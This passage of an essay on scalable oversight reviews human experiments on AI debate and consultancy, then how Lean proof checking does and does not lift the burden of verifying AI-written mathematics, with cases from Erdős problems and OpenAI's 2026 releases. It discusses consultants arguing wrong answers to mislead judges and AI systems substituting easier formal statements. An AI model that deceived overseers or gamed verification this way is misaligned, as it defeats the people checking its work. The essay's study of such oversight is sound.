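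Model judges cost little enough that researchers can run many comparisons. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from models and 507 from people. Researchers can use such experiments to identify which part of a protocol carries useful information, as Elasky and colleagues did by removing the rebuttals. But they can't use them to measure how often a person would overlook the decisive sentence or stop reading before reaching it.

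Carro and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's result is weak evidence about people, because the effect of debate varied so much between models. When they asked models about the same subjects without instructing them to hold any particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which was not statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Most of these models had also probably learned many of the facts in training, whereas people had started near or below chance.

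### Why the results differ

The human experiments differ most in how reliable the single adviser was. The last column shows the score a judge would get by always agreeing with that adviser.

| Experiment | With the help tested | Comparison | Always agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% (debate) | 74% (consultant) | 50% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% (debate) | 60% (consultant) | about 50% |
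| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 73% (chat and two arguments) | 69% (chat) | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 73% (AI answer, web and list) | 74% (AI answer and web) | 75% |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% (debate) | 49% (consultant) | about 50% |

Debate has less of an advantage over consultancy when the consultant is right more often. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges answered correctly about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If the consultant had been right three-quarters of the time instead of half the time, and judges had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 72%, slightly higher than the 70% they reached with debate. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' human consultants gives about 81%, which would have reduced debate's lead from ten points to three.

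These changes in average accuracy do not affect soundness. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time, while debates produced wrong verdicts 16% of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 63% and 30%. Accepting what a system says may give the most accurate answers if it is usually right, but someone who suspects that it is trying to deceive her has a much better reason to want an opponent arguing against it.

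Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people using an oversight method did better than people who simply consulted a leading AI model that had chosen its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not qualify, because they told the AI consultant which side to take.

The debaters' advantage in information also matters. Michael and colleagues' debaters could prove what the story said, and their judges were by far the most accurate. Carro and colleagues' debaters could only make assertions, so judges had to assess how plausible they were. But access to evidence is not enough by itself. The freelancers could search the whole internet and still did no better than GPT-4, and they had no opponent to show them which evidence counted against GPT-4's answer.

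A judge's initial confidence may explain some of the remaining variation. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate's lead over consultancy was 20 percentage points among judges who began with low confidence and 7 points among those who began with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Opposing arguments seem to help most when judges are undecided, and judges who know that an AI system is usually right can settle on its answer for that reason alone.

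All these questions had two answer options, and judges could settle most of them with a few facts. None required a judge to follow dozens of dependent steps, unlike Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, where neither side could find the flaw. Good results on short factual disputes are therefore little evidence that people could judge a long proof or safety analysis with the same help.

### Whether more effort would have helped

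In these human experiments, Michael, Rahman, Recchia, Carro and their colleagues compared kinds of help. They did not randomly assign people to be rested or tired, or to have more or less time, so their results can't show how fatigue or limited effort changes the benefit of debate.

Michael and colleagues did penalize judges for effort. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time she chose to continue. Answering 50% without continuing scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 with human consultants, so they would have scored better by answering 50% at once than by consulting. The penalty may also have encouraged judges to stop too soon. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In 38%, they had missed a clear argument from the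 honest debater. But every judge faced the same penalty, so it is impossible to tell how many of these mistakes a lower one would have prevented.

Recchia and colleagues' first study came closest to a randomised test of effort. Telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference to accuracy. However, the bonus was an odd incentive. It depended on whether an AI model that imitated a participant's questioning would do better on other questions, and nobody earned it.

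In the second study, later participants could earn $15 for each correct answer and were allowed to research for more than 20 minutes, though few took longer. Earlier participants who had the AI-written lists did slightly worse than those who didn't, but this difference disappeared in the later group. The pay, instructions and participants had all changed, so it is unclear which change mattered.

Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether extra time makes judges more or less accurate when their initial belief is wrong. With another 20 minutes, a judge might find the fact that refutes the AI's answer, or she might find three more true statements that seem to support it.

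## Machine-checked proofs and what people still have to read

Mathematicians have already tried giving expert checkers years of extra time. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid stacking grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74%. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), the proof consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code.

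The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify it, because they could not check all the computer calculations. They had examined many separate claims closely and found them essentially correct. Robert MacPherson, one of the editors, told Hales that the referees would not be able to certify the proof later either, because they had run out of energy. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their certification.

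By then Hales had started a project to have a computer check every inference. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the resulting proof, which uses two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. A computer needs about five hours to confirm that the conjecture follows from three claims that require heavy computation. One of these, a long list of inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours to check.

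### What the trusted program does

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. People or AI systems use it to write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Most of the recent AI work in mathematics uses a proof assistant called Lean.

Lean gives every object a type, such as "whole number". A statement is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone gives this function a proof of some other statement C, the types do not match and Lean rejects the step. The proof of a hard theorem is one very large object built this way. To check it, Lean works out the object's type and compares that type with the theorem's statement.

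A small part of the program, the kernel, does this checking. Hardly anyone could write such objects by hand, so users rely on tactics, which are programs that fill in missing steps, and increasingly on AI models. Nobody has to trust these tools, because the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a faulty tactic can waste time but can't get a false step accepted.

The kernel carries out its millionth check exactly as it did its first, so a longer proof takes more computing time but does not make the later checks less reliable. A kernel is still a program and can have bugs, so it is not perfectly reliable. But specialists can read a small kernel in full (HOL Light's has only a few hundred lines). Programmers have also written separate kernels for Lean, so a user can check the same proof with two of them.

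### What a person has to judge

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to judge:

- whether the statement says what its author meant;
- whether the definitions it uses are the right ones;
- whether anyone has added an unwanted axiom.

For the Kepler conjecture, this takes little reading. The formal version represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set V of their centres, any two of which are at least 2 apart. It states that for every such V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a large ball of radius r around the origin contains at most

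πr³/√18 + cr²

points of V. Each small ball has 1/r³ of the large ball's volume, so dividing by r³ gives the share of space filled, which is at most π/√18 + c/r. The second term allows for balls at the edge and vanishes as r grows. That leaves π/√18, or about 74.05%, which is the density of the stacked oranges. A mathematician can confirm all this in a few minutes without opening the proof.

Definitions can mislead a reader because they look familiar. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement "n − 1 is less than n for every n" is true of the integers but false of Lean's natural numbers, because there 0 − 1 = 0.

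A statement can also leave something out. Suppose a company orders a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because nobody required the output to contain the same items as the input. The organiser's list had the same fault because it omitted rooms, so a machine-checked proof of all 860 requirements would not have revealed the two workshops in Room 2.

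Unwanted axioms are easier to find. Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry" and declare any statement an axiom, but one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether the proof has gaps. In ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most three standard axioms. The command does not list conditions written into the theorem itself, which may contradict each other. A theorem about "every schedule in which two sessions overlap and no sessions overlap" is true whatever it claims about those schedules, because no such schedule exists.

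### The easier of two questions

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Problem 124 from a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked a forum of Lean users whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

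The problem starts with a set of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The set 3, 4, 7 qualifies, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each number has a list of powers: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on for 3, then 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on for 4, and 1, 7, 49 and so on for 7. Erdős asked in 1997 whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. In an earlier paper, he, Burr, Graham and Li asked a harder question, in which the sums can't use the 1s or, more generally, any power below the k-th for any chosen k, and the numbers in the set must have no common factor.

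The easier question has a short answer. In order, the entries are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. A known result, Brown's criterion, implies that every positive whole number is a sum of entries if the list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most 1 more than the total of those before it. Let N be any entry above 1. The powers of d that are smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these totals for every d in the set gives at least N − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. N is therefore at most 1 more than the total before it, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the list for this set would start at 3 and the argument would fail at the first entry.

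Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, confirmed on the forum that Aristotle's proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked. But the proof did not appear to address the harder question. Bloom also doubted that many people had seriously tried the easier one, though it had in a sense been open for almost thirty years. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures now has a separate statement for each question.

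Lean had correctly checked the proof, and the formal statement matched what Erdős wrote in 1997. Anyone who mistook the result for a solution to the harder problem could have found the error only by comparing the statement with the original papers. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, the Harmonic mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the formal proof for another Erdős problem, number 367, but wrote the final statement himself to guard against AI exploits.

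### When the code and the announcement differ

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a paper with a Lean proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true has to check the paper as if there were no formal proof.

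In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies much of particle physics. It described this as part of another of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private and later released the Lean code. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only "weak existence". Roughly, this means that a sequence of ever finer approximations has some limit, which may lack the properties the theory needs. The official description of the problem excludes such proofs unless they also establish properties of the limit. Rerunning the code can't settle this dispute, because Woit objects to what OpenAI said the theorem achieves.

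### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, it supplied a Lean proof for each one and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which a model attempted about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

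The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas a later Infobae report credits outside experts. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but nobody had carefully read all the rest, so the overall error rate is unknown.

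Independent checking has been slow. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In late October, Bañuelos (2026) wrote in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that nobody yet knew which results were right. A month later, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%, and reported that more papers had needed correction for errors that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

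Bañuelos reports that Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting an AI proof of one conjecture, then found that OpenAI's release also contained a proof of it. If two specialists needed ten days for each of the roughly 216 families without a formalised main result, the work would total about twenty years of one person's time. This very rough estimate is based on a single case and leaves out the difficulty of finding the right specialists.

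A Lean proof saves this effort only for readers who just want to know whether a theorem is true. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. A formal proof could convince him of the result without making the manuscript clearer.

### Whether the problem has only moved

In an appendix to their paper on comparing AI models, Marro and colleagues argue that AI-written formal proofs only move the problem to verifying those proofs. If a formal proof is short enough for a person to inspect, she could have checked an informal version instead, and if it is too long, she has to trust the AI system she wanted to evaluate.

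A person does not have to read a million-line Lean proof or trust the model that wrote it. Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, will reject any invalid step if the kernel is sound, even if the model is dishonest. The person still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, but these can be short even when the proof is very long, as they are for the Kepler conjecture.

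The objection is much stronger when the AI system also writes the statement and definitions. In 2025, Buzzard pointed out that Lean's main mathematical library still lacked the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium problem. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal, and the library defined the curves but neither quantity. If an AI system supplied hundreds of pages of new definitions along with a proof, the kernel would not detect a definition of the wrong quantity, so a person would again have to read all of a long text that she could not have written.

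Marro and colleagues also point out that many important tasks are hard to formalise and that a formal specification can itself be wrong, problems that a kernel check does not solve. They add that proof assistants need extensive human guidance for difficult results, but this objection is weaker now that AI systems have begun to write formal proofs themselves. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution.

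A formal statement is easier to trust if people settle it before the AI system starts, because the system then cannot substitute an easier question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this with 68 open problems, each of which an AI system must prove or disprove in Lean. The best model tested scored 3%. Users can also test a definition on known cases, for example by proving that a schedule with a double-booked speaker does not count as conflict-free. For an important claim, two people could write formal statements separately and ask the AI system to prove them equivalent, though the proof will not reveal a misunderstanding that both people share.

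### Claims without an agreed formal statement

Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, people rarely agree on a statement that a proof assistant could check. A conference schedule is a partial exception, because the organiser can define every kind of conflict. A program can then prove that the schedule fits the records, but not that the records are right. If a speaker's flight has changed and nobody has updated her availability, a schedule with a valid proof can still put her keynote at a time when she can't be there.

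The claim that a bridge is safe for forty-tonne lorries is much harder to formalise. An engineer could prove that if the steel has a certain strength and the traffic stays below a certain weight, no beam will exceed its permitted load. The strength of the steel would be an assumption of the proof, so someone would still have to inspect the steel for rust. The engineer would also have to define "safe" by deciding how small the chance of collapse must be, over how many years, and whether to allow for floods or a collision with a ship. Competent engineers could choose different definitions, and no proof could establish which one the public had in mind.

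Claims about evidence also depend on judgments that nobody has reduced to rules. To formalise "caffeine helps students learn", someone would have to define learning, decide which flaws disqualify a study, and assume that each published paper accurately reports what happened. A proof assistant could check the statistics that follow from these choices, but experts could reasonably reject the choices.

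Proving that an AI system is safe is difficult partly because nobody can list every way it could cause harm. A developer might prove that a chatbot never produces any of 500 forbidden phrases, but it could still give the same dangerous instructions in other words. A broader property, such as "never helps anyone to build a weapon", would require the developer to define help across every possible conversation, including those where the answer to an innocent question supplies one missing piece. A property precise enough to prove may therefore be much weaker than the one people care about. The engineer can still formalise her load calculation and have a program check it, which leaves her more time to inspect the steel and argue about what "safe" should mean.
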